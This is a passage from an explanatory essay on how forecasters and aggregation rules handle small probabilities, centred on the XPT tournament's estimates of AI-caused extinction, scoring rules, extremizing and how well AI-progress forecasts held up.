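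Examples can improve an estimate as well as distort it. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the correct figure of around 1 in 50,000. Karger acknowledged that one lucky revision proves little. But he also described early results from an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, with a few hundred participants so far, in which some ways of asking about unlikely events produced more accurate answers than others.

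Lightning was a useful comparison for stings because both are rare accidents and Rodriguez had some idea which was more common. It is much less useful for AI extinction, because knowing how often lightning kills people can help someone understand what 1 in 300,000 means but not judge whether the risk from AI is higher.

### Events that people ignore until someone asks

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat an unlikely event as impossible. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute, says that people do this in most situations, but that they tend to treat the event as much more likely than it is when someone asks them to think about it. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the idea in physics that measuring something can disturb it.

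Personal experience helps explain why people ignore rare events. Suppose a kind of trip ends in an accident once in 1,000 times, and 1,000 people each take 100 trips. About 905 of them never have an accident, so their experience suggests that the risk is zero. The other 95 have at least one accident in their 100 trips, which suggests a risk of 1% or more, at least ten times the true rate. Most people therefore underestimate the danger, even though the group's combined experience is accurate.

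Someone who reads about a rare accident has to picture it, and may then give it too much weight when making a choice, as in Prelec's formula for racetrack bettors.

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people who don't think about the subject may act as if the chance were zero. The S&P analyst who said he didn't care about an AI apocalypse might be one of them. But anyone who answers a survey question about such a catastrophe has just had to imagine one. On this account, surveys and tournaments are more likely to overstate the risk, while ordinary investment prices are more likely to leave it out.

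During four months of discussion in the XPT, the AI experts' median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. If attention kept pushing estimates up, both should have risen. Karger puts little weight on this change, partly because other events at the time could have caused it. The first question may also have raised everyone's estimate before the discussion began.

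### Random mistakes near zero

The average forecast can be too high even if no forecaster tends to exaggerate. If an event has a true chance of 0.1%, an estimate can be at most 0.1 percentage points too low but up to 99.9 points too high.

Suppose 95 people correctly answer 0.1% and five others pick a number at random between 0% and 100%. The random answers average about 50%, so the group's average is about 2.6%, or 26 times the true chance. If the true chance were 50% and the other 95 people said so, the five random answers would leave the average at about 50%. Careless answers therefore look like a bias toward overstating rare events. The median in the first case stays at 0.1%, which is one reason the choice between medians and means matters.

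Mistakes can also cancel out as ratios but not in an average. If the true chance is 0.1%, and half the forecasters are ten times too high and half are ten times too low, they answer 1% and 0.01%. The mean is about 0.5%, or about five times the true chance.

The median is reliable only if people are as likely to guess too low as too high. In a comment on Morris's post, Stan Pinsent doubts this. He thinks someone who believes the chance is 0.000001% is much more likely to say 0.001% than someone who believes it is 0.001% is to say 0.000001%, because 0.001% sounds like a number for the most unlikely things imaginable. He suggests first asking people which range the chance falls in (1 in 10 to 1 in 100, 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and so on), then asking for an exact figure.

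Forecasters may also picture the wrong event. The XPT's extinction questions required the population to fall below 5,000, so more than 99.9999% of humanity would have to die. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, suspects that many participants were thinking of losses between 99% and 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive. Such disasters are more likely than extinction, so even a forecaster who judged their probability perfectly would give too high a figure for the question as written. Grilo suggests asking about several intermediate death tolls.

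### What scoring rules reward

The Brier score gives forecasters little incentive to fix these errors. Stating 1% for an event with a 0.1% chance worsens the expected score by only 0.000081. If a tournament deducted $100 times the Brier score from a prize, that tenfold error would cost less than a cent on average. Stating 60% for an event with an even chance would cost a dollar on average, so a forecaster with limited time has more reason to spend it on questions like the second.

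The *logarithmic score*, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, penalizes errors in small probabilities more heavily. The table shows the expected penalty for three errors under each rule, with the logarithmic penalty in bits.

| True chance | Stated chance | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.029 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.010 |
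| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.020 |

Under the Brier score, the penalty for stating 1% for a 0.1% event is less than a hundredth of the penalty for the error on the even-chance event. Under the logarithmic score, it is about a third. The logarithmic penalty is also twice as large for understating a risk as for overstating it in this example. A forecaster who says 0% faces an unlimited logarithmic penalty if the event happens.

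Both rules reward honesty, but an honest answer may later look too high. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely to have a 0.1% chance or a 1% chance. Her best answer under either rule is the average, 0.55%. If the chance is really 0.1%, she will have overstated it more than fivefold without making a mistake. Someone who is unsure about the order of magnitude will usually give an answer that is closer, in ratio terms, to the high end of the range.

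For questions about 2100, the XPT rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, so someone who noticed that people exaggerate small probabilities would have gained nothing by correcting for it.

### Limits on extreme answers

Some forecasting systems restrict how small an answer can be. Suppose a website accepts only whole percentages from 1 to 99, and 60 of its 100 forecasters believe an event has a 0.01% chance. All 60 have to enter 1%, so the site displays a median of 1%, a hundred times what most of the forecasters believe. Readers can't tell this from a sincere 1%. Kalshi's minimum price of 1 cent had the same effect on traders.

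Researchers also limit answers when they score them, because the logarithmic score can otherwise become infinite. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI forecasters, capped answers at 99.9% for one set of questions, so a model that was certain and correct scored no better than one that said 99.9%.

Limits of this kind can't explain the XPT's figures, because the form accepted 0.0001% for AI extinction by 2030 and would also have accepted a tiny number for 2100.

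### AI models in a simulated city

Researchers cannot rerun the real world to check whether a 1% forecast should have been 0.1%, so Lee, Karger and colleagues used a simulation, Micropolis, which is an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They let 15 cities develop without a mayor, paused each one twice, and ran it forward 1,000 times from each pause with different random numbers. If a disaster happened in 15 of the 1,000 runs, they took its true chance to be 1.5%.

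They then gave 24 AI models a written report on each paused city and asked about events over the next three to ten game years. Of the 3,000 questions each model answered, 940 concerned events that happened in at least one run but no more than 5% of runs. The average chance of these events was 1.5%, and every model overstated it, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. Answering 5% every time would have done better than any of the models.

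More capable models overstated the chances of rare events less, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between general capability and average forecast. The researchers also tested the models on 206 true-or-false statements about how the game Micropolis works. Among models of similar general capability, those that scored higher on this test tended to be better at forecasting events with middling chances, but there was little sign that they forecast rare events better.

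The models may also have had poor incentives. Lee and colleagues told them that the Brier score would determine their results, but used the stricter logarithmic score to assess forecasts of rare events. They haven't tested whether naming the logarithmic score in the instructions would change the answers. They also asked most models to use as little reasoning as possible, so the results may not show what the models can do with more reasoning.

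### Selecting questions because they were rare

Some of this overstatement would appear even if every forecast were reasonable. The researchers chose the 940 questions after the reruns had shown which events were rare, but the models had only the written reports. Suppose two cities look identical in the reports, but a disaster has a 1% chance in one and a 19% chance in the other. The best forecast for both is 10%. If a researcher then keeps only events with a chance below 5%, the second city is excluded and the 10% forecast for the first looks ten times too high.

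This effect was also large in a second game, FreeCiv, where computer players build rival civilizations. The models gave an average of 21% to events with an average chance of 2%. A simple rule based on how often similar events happened in the other simulated games gave 17%. The rule has no psychological habits, yet it overstated the chances of these events by 15 percentage points, compared with 19 for the models.

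The FreeCiv models' forecasts were only weakly related to the true chances, so they were too high for rare events and too low for common ones. For events with middling chances, averaging 50%, the models' average forecast was 31%. On events with a chance of 95% or more, every model did worse than if it had always answered 50%.

Selection can't account for all of the overstatement in Micropolis, however, because the overstatement varied with the number of questions the models saw at once. In a separate test, eight models answered questions about five of the cities, either one at a time or in batches. They overstated the chances of rare events by an average of 15 percentage points with one question at a time, 10 points with four and 7 points with 50. The events and their true chances were the same each time. A longer list may have helped the models compare rare events with common ones, much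 as lightning helped Rodriguez, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

Examples also seem to have influenced the models. The instructions showed the answer format with two sample probabilities, 0.65 and 0.03. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 in 24.5% of cases when it was given one question at a time, compared with 1.9% when it was given two. This resembles how some survey respondents picked the lowest probability on the list. But excluding the answers of 0.65 removed only part of the difference between single questions and batches.

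### When the error runs the other way

The same forecaster can overstate the chance of a rare event and still understate how extreme an outcome might be. Lee and colleagues also asked the models to forecast quantities, such as how many cities a civilization would capture, by giving a number that the result had only a 25% chance of exceeding. For FreeCiv questions 150 turns ahead, the results exceeded that number 56% of the time. For historical measles cases in the United States, forecast 20 weeks ahead, they exceeded it 82% of the time.

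A result with a 25% chance is far less rare than a catastrophe, so these errors don't show how the models would estimate the chance of one. But they suggest that a question's wording could affect whether the answer is too high or too low. Asking whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity might produce too high a probability, while asking for the worst plausible death toll from AI might produce too low a number.

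The Micropolis results don't justify correcting published forecasts, for example by dividing the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by three to get 0.7%. Even the model with the lowest average overstated rare events about threefold, but a thousand reruns had already shown that those events were rare, and no reruns exist for AI catastrophe.

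## How the rule for combining forecasts changes a small probability

Even if every forecaster answered carefully, someone would still have to combine the answers into one figure. The choice of rule matters little when the answers are close together, but it can change the result more than 200-fold when they range from one in 100,000 to one in five. By comparison, racetrack odds overstate the chance of a 100/1 horse only by a factor of two.

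### Four rules applied to five forecasts

Suppose five people put the chance of a disaster at 0.001%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 20%. The *mean*, 4.7%, is the sum of their answers divided by five, and the 20% forecast supplies 85% of that sum. The *median*, 0.4%, is the middle answer, and it would stay the same even if the two highest forecasts were both 90%.

The *geometric mean of odds* is the fifth root of the product of the five experts' odds, where a probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). Here it is 0.00315, which is a probability of 0.31%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, or *log-odds*, gives the same answer. The log-odds are −11.5, −6.9, −5.5, −3.5 and −1.4, which average −5.76, the natural logarithm of 0.00315. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) calls this rule logarithmic pooling and interprets it as averaging the experts' evidence.

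*Extremizing* moves the combined probability further from 50%, usually by multiplying the log-odds by a number greater than 1. Multiplying −5.76 (about 0.3%) by 1.5 gives −8.64, or a probability of about 0.02%. Le's correction for market prices uses the same formula, with the calibration slope as the multiplier.

| Rule | All five forecasts | Without the 20% forecast | Without the 0.001% forecast |
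|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.7% | 0.88% | 5.9% |
| Median | 0.4% | 0.25% | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.31% | 0.11% | 1.3% |
| Geometric mean, extremized by 1.5 | 0.02% | 0.003% | 0.15% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answer, while the geometric mean is also very sensitive to the lowest. If the least worried forecaster had said 0.01% instead of 0.001%, the geometric mean would have been 0.50%, but the mean would have risen by only 0.002 percentage points.

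Extremizing changes small probabilities proportionally much more than it changes those near 50%. Multiplying the log odds by 1.5 turns 40% into 35%, 1% into 0.1%, and 0.01% into one in a million.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) point out in *Every pooling rule has its world* that a test can't distinguish these rules if it checks only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%. If two forecasts are 30% and 80%, the mean is 55% and the geometric mean of odds is 57%, so both rules predict the event. With the five forecasts above, all four rules predict no disaster, but a government that takes precautions against any risk above 1% would act only if it used the mean.

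### Extremizing assumes separate evidence

Whether extremizing makes sense depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see one toss land heads and put the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds. If they watched the same toss, two-thirds is also the right combined answer. If they watched different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice, so the right answer is three-quarters. Averaging gives two-thirds either way, so in the second case the average needs extremizing by a factor of about 1.6.

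The right factor for this coin is much smaller when the outcome is unlikely. Suppose each expert instead sees 98 tosses, all tails, and so gives heads a 1% chance on the next toss. If the two experts watched different tosses, the coin has landed tails 196 times, and the chance of heads is 1 in 198, or about 0.5%. A factor of 1.15 is enough to move the forecast from 1% to 0.5%. A factor of 1.6 would give 0.06%, about an eighth of the correct value.

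Extremizing can even move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose two forecasters both start from a 0.1% chance of disaster, and each then finds an independent piece of evidence that raises her estimate to 1%. Tammet and colleagues give a formula for this case, where π is the shared starting probability:

combined odds = first odds × second odds × (1 − π)/π

Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds about tenfold, so together they raise the chance to about 9%. If the forecasters had instead started from 50% and their evidence had lowered both estimates to 1%, the formula would give 0.01%. Extremizing away from 50% is therefore right only in the second case, even though both forecasts are 1% in each.

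Satopää and Ungar (2015) define extremizing as moving an average away from the *marginal mean*, which is roughly the probability a forecaster would give before seeing any specific evidence. If that starting point were 0.01% for the five forecasts above, a factor of 1.5 would raise the combined 0.31% to 1.7% instead of lowering it to 0.02%. For AI catastrophe, forecasters don't agree on a starting point, so they can't agree on which way to extremize.

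The case for extremizing also weakens as forecasters share more information. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that the best combined forecast is then sometimes less extreme than the average. XPT participants shared a lot of information because they worked in teams, read each other's reasoning and saw other teams' forecasts.

### Tests on middling questions

Extremizing has nevertheless done well in tests. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 in which it improved scores in forecasting tournaments. One used about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* compared several rules on 899 settled Metaculus questions. Lower scores are better in both columns.

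| Rule | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Extremized geometric mean of odds | 0.126 | 0.393 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.410 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.418 |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.439 |
| Answering 36% every time | 0.230 | 0.652 |

The extremizing factor in the first row rises with the number of forecasters, from about 1.5 for five people toward 1.73 for large groups. The theory behind it comes from Neyman and Roughgarden (2021). *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* shows that no rule can guarantee good results if the experts' knowledge can take any form. The paper's guarantee requires the experts' information to be partly interchangeable.

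The last row of the table shows that the events happened 36% of the time overall, so these questions are very different from questions about AI catastrophe. Tournament organizers tend to choose questions that will be settled soon and whose answers are in doubt. Karger told Rodriguez that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

Adding rare events to the sample might not have changed the ranking by Brier score much. When a disaster doesn't happen, a forecast of 4.7% scores 0.0022 worse than one of 0.02%, which is less than a fifth of the gap between the best and worst rules in the table. A rule could therefore rank first by doing well on events with a 30% chance, even if it were wrong by a factor of a hundred about rare ones.

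*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that on any non-trivial problem, moving a combined forecast slightly toward the extreme is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. The proof doesn't cover a change as large as cutting 0.31% to 0.02%.

### Rival models or noise

The mean is the right rule when the forecasts are alternatives and only one is true. Suppose the five forecasts come from five theories about AI, each equally likely to be correct. Then there is a one-in-five chance that the risk is 20%, which alone makes the overall risk at least 4%. The geometric mean would understate the risk 15-fold, and any estimate of expected deaths based on it would be too low by the same factor. Tammet and colleagues show that averaging is correct whenever the uncertainty is about which model or expert applies.

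This argument depends on how likely each theory is. Using a simple mean amounts to assuming that the most worried person is as likely to be right as anyone else. If the theory behind the 20% forecast instead has only a 1% chance of being right, and the other four share the rest equally, the average falls to 1.1%.

Some of the disagreement in the XPT looks like a clash of theories. Hadshar reports that participants argued about whether AI systems would keep improving as developers made them larger, whether an AI would bother to kill people in remote places, and whether humans would give AI control of critical systems. But participants were supposed to take such doubts into account before answering. Someone who gives the pessimists a 10% chance of being right, and thinks the risk would be 20% if they were, has already included two percentage points in her answer for that possibility. Averaging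 her answer with the pessimists' gives their theory more weight than she thinks it deserves.

The mean is a poor rule when the high answers are mistakes. One superforecaster in the XPT initially gave a 21.9% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2030. In a group of 88, that answer would make the mean 0.25% even if everyone else said zero. The group's final median was 0.0001%, about 2,500 times lower. The 21.9% may have been a considered view, but not every participant was careful. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, told Rodriguez that some were of very high quality and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand.

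Careless answers can also be too low. These barely affect the mean, but a few can greatly lower the geometric mean. The median is little affected by careless answers at either end, but it also doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are.

### The spread of answers in the XPT

In the XPT's data, 163 participants, including experts in other fields, gave a probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100. Seven answered exactly zero, and six of those were superforecasters. The other answers ranged from about one in 100 billion to 92%. Even without the top and bottom 5% of these, they ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

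The AI experts agreed more with one another about 2100 than the superforecasters did, although most of their answers still ranged from one in a thousand to near certainty. The experts' highest answer on extinction by 2030 was about ten billion times their lowest.

The published medians can look more certain than this. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the 95% intervals for the chance of extinction from any cause were quite narrow, with upper ends only two to five times the lower ends. Another reader explained that these intervals show how precisely the survey estimates each group's median, not how much its members disagree.

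The next table combines the 156 answers above zero. It converts each forecast for 2100 into a constant annual risk over 78 years, combines the annual risks, and converts the result back into a forecast for 2100.

| Rule | Combined annual risk | Implied chance of AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.12% | 8.9% |
| Median | 0.013% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0.43% |

The mean is about 20 times the geometric mean. Averaging the forecasts for 2100 directly would give a somewhat lower mean, because converting them to annual risks gives extra weight to the highest answers. The 92% forecast is 92 times the median for 2100, but it converts to an annual risk of 3.19%, almost 250 times the median annual risk.

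Extremizing is even more sensitive to the choice of period. Multiplying the log-odds for 2100 by 1.5 lowers the geometric mean from 0.43% to 0.03%. Extremizing the annual risk by the same factor and then adding it up over 78 years gives 0.003%. The tenfold difference arises only because the first calculation treats 50% as the neutral point for the 78-year risk, while the second treats it as the neutral point for the annual risk.

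The seven answers of zero create a different problem, because multiplying by zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other 162 people said. Leaving the zeros out, as in the table, discards the least worried participants. Replacing them requires guessing what those participants meant, since some may have thought extinction impossible and others may have rounded down a tiny number. If all seven meant one in a million, the geometric mean for 2100 falls from 0.43% to 0.30%, and if they meant one in a quadrillion, it falls to 0.12%. Restoring the zeros lowers the arithmetic mean only from 8.9% to 8.6% and moves the median by three or four places in the ranking.

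### Who took part

The figures also depend on who took part. The overall median was 1.0%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Slightly more than half of the respondents were superforecasters, and the median would probably have been higher with more experts. Weighting the two groups' medians equally gives 1.1% with the geometric mean of odds and 1.7% with the arithmetic mean.

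Karger told Rodriguez that the experts were "in many ways a convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months making forecasts. He said the organizers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks and asked their own contacts to pass on the invitation. About 500 people applied, and research assistants then judged who counted as an expert.

Of the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. If people who go to these meetups are unusually worried about AI, the experts' 3% estimate overstates what AI experts in general believe. But the experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear war, which is a less distinctive concern of the movement. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement notes that the experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.55%. That is over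 seven times the superforecasters' figure and 5.5 times the estimate that Toby Ord, a philosopher prominent in effective altruism, gave for a broader category of nuclear disasters.

According to Karger, both the experts and the superforecasters put the probability of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts did not give higher estimates than the superforecasters for every risk. He thinks past data made a reasonable estimate easier on this question.

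People who are willing to join a forecasting tournament may also be more worried about AI. A commenter on the same announcement argues that spending months on a tournament is normal for a superforecaster but odd for a researcher. Researchers who agree to do it may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The commenter suggests giving all participants personality tests and recruiting a comparison group of academics who work on unrelated subjects.

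Superforecasters may not represent all good forecasters either. Another commenter notes that Metaculus and Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, both did well in contests run by the blogger Scott Alexander and give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admits that a few examples are weak evidence.

Experts were also much more likely than superforecasters to leave before the tournament ended. Karger thinks this is a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but he is less worried about its effect on the overall figures. Some of the fall in the AI experts' median could be due to which experts left.

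When a group is split into two camps, uneven dropout can change the median much more than the mean. Suppose 55 of 100 experts say 1% and 45 say 10%. If 32 from the first camp and 19 from the second drop out, the dropout rate is 51%, the same rate as among the XPT's experts. The median rises from 1% to 10%, while the mean rises only from 5.1% to 5.8%.

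## Whether an AI catastrophe is a long shot at all

Correcting for a longshot bias means lowering a small forecast, which helps only if the event is unlikely. If a crowd puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% and the true chance is 2%, lowering the forecast by a third fixes it. If the true chance is 10%, the forecast was already about three times too low, and the same correction makes it five times too low.

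A crowd's overall record may not show which of these is happening. Suppose a crowd answers 3% on each of 1,000 questions. On 950 of them, about topics like elections and sports, the true chance is 2%. On the other 50, about AI, it is 20%. About 29 of the 1,000 events will happen, close to the 30 the forecasts imply, so the crowd looks almost perfectly calibrated. Yet it overstates most of the chances by half and understates the AI ones nearly sevenfold. A correction learned from the 950 would lower every forecast, which would make the 50 about AI worse.

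### Choosing a comparison class

Forecasters often start from a *base rate*, how often similar events have happened, and then adjust it for whatever is special about the case. *Book Review* (2016), which discusses psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on superforecasters, gives the example of war between the Koreas. They last fought about 50 years ago, so the chance of war in any decade shouldn't be more than about 20%. North Korea has fewer allies than it used to, which might lower the figure to 15%.

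The starting estimate for the chance that AI causes human extinction depends almost entirely on which past events count as similar. Under one simple rule, something that has not happened in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. Humans have survived for about 3,000 centuries, which gives a 0.03% chance of extinction in the next one, but nobody had advanced AI in any of those centuries. If the relevant trials are inventions that could plausibly kill most of humanity, there may have been only two, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and the rule gives 25%. That figure rests on very little evidence, since either invention could still kill most of humanity.

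The alternative is to reason directly about how capable AI will become, what it will try to do and who will be able to stop it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough expert judgments of this kind are normal in managing risk. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger had no large set of trials either.

Specialist knowledge sometimes improves on a general base rate, even over decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. People who knew about nuclear programs could improve on an average rate for all countries, which would have given Pakistan the same chance of acquiring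 nuclear weapons as Iceland.

The study was small, and the forecasters had little time to think. Its results also depend on how history happened to turn out. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, but disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. The researchers also warn that experts have career reasons to see danger in their own subject, which could apply to AI experts too. And unlike proliferation specialists, who could study countries that had already built a bomb, AI experts have no past catastrophe to study.

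### How the XPT's short-run questions turned out

Forecasts of AI progress at least have results to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025, out of 172 in the tournament. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading. These are the probabilities that the two groups gave in 2022 to what AI went on to achieve, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports them:

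| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Olympiad, close to the 2.13% they gave an AI catastrophe by 2100. AI did win gold. Treating the 2.3% as a typical racetrack longshot would have lowered it to about 1.6% and made the forecast less accurate.

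The results favor the experts much more strongly if they count as four surprises rather than one. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, those ratios would multiply to favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single surprise, the average probabilities favor the experts by only 2.5 to 1.

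The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt got a similar result when he tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. The superforecasters, from the company Hypermind, were the furthest off, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated.

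But forecasters sometimes expect too much change. The XPT's participants overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tons in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tons and the experts' was 600,000, or 32 and 60 times the actual amount. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they tend to expect a lot from technology in general.

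Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many unlikely events on the list, which did not happen. Group medians were much more accurate than individual answers, but there is only weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule, and they did not beat the trend rule.

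For AI, the no-change rule predicts no catastrophe, since there has never been one. Extending the trend predicts far more capable systems, but not whether they will kill anyone.

### AI forecasts settled in 2026

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI after 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared events with several groups' forecasts, including those he made as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

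| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Median AI researcher, December 2024: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 | September 2026 |

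Todd's two forecasts were higher than most of the panel's. Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that the panel's median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, solved a second such problem when he proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians checked the proof's 17 million lines by computer within a day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Just before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was for a solution in about 2035. Claude's own estimate of the chance of success within 40 days had been 0.05% (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

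Traders then became much more optimistic about another Millennium Prize problem, P versus NP. Within about a week, the price of a contract on someone resolving it before 2028 rose from 5 cents to more than 50. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5 cents was too low.

Some forecasts held up, and a few predicted faster progress than has occurred. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has advanced at 70% to 90% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

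The Riemann forecast also attracts attention because it failed so badly. Looking only at events that happened makes past forecasts look too low, just as looking only at rare events in the simulated city made the AI models' forecasts look too high. The XPT's four AI questions are better evidence because the organizers chose them in advance.

### From faster progress to catastrophe

Underestimating AI's mathematical ability by a factor of ten doesn't imply underestimating the chance of a catastrophe by the same factor. If the danger comes from very capable AI, the chance of catastrophe is the chance that such AI exists multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Test scores are mainly evidence about whether such AI will exist, and the chance that it will by 2100 is already high.

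In a spring 2026 survey, superforecasters and experts both gave a median 80% chance that, before 2100, most of their panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines such intelligence as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If the XPT's superforecasters had held the same view, and all the risk came from such systems, increasing that chance from 80% to 100% would have raised their forecast for a catastrophe only from 2.13% to about 2.7%.

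Near-term forecasts depend much more on the speed of progress than long-term ones do. The superforecasters' medians imply a risk of about 0.001% a year until 2030, 0.036% a year from then until 2050, and 0.028% a year after that. If AI is ten years ahead of the schedule they had in mind, and the risk comes ten years earlier too, their figure for 2030 rises from 0.01% to about 0.37%, while their figure for 2100 rises only from about 2.1% to about 2.4%.

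Faster progress could also raise the chance that capable AI causes a catastrophe, because developers and governments would have less time to prepare. But AI's small effect on growth and jobs so far shows that its abilities can grow faster than its effects on the world. This is only limited reassurance, because a catastrophe might require only one system or one group of people misusing it.

Superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's importance without becoming especially pessimistic about it. The institute asked them in 2025 and again in 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. Their average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' increase. Yet 69.8% of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

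The XPT also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled short-run questions and their forecasts of various risks by 2100. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the accuracy scores include questions about hydrogen prices and carbon capture. A test using only the four AI questions would be more relevant, but their results are too few and too closely related to rank people reliably.

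### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

Very small forecasts have a further problem, whatever comparison class they come from. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

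Suppose a report calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance. Readers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million. This makes the overall chance of disaster about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

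The chance that a scientific argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also examined an argument that the particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory would not destroy the Earth. The argument put the risk below two in a billion per year, but it had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%.

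That argument had a gap. It relied on the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, but nobody could be alive to observe the destruction of their own planet. Two researchers noticed the gap only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk, one in a trillion per year, was nevertheless lower than the original.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed argument could overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but they argue that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a chance of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the Large Hadron Collider. Even if the true figure were lower, the difference would hardly matter.

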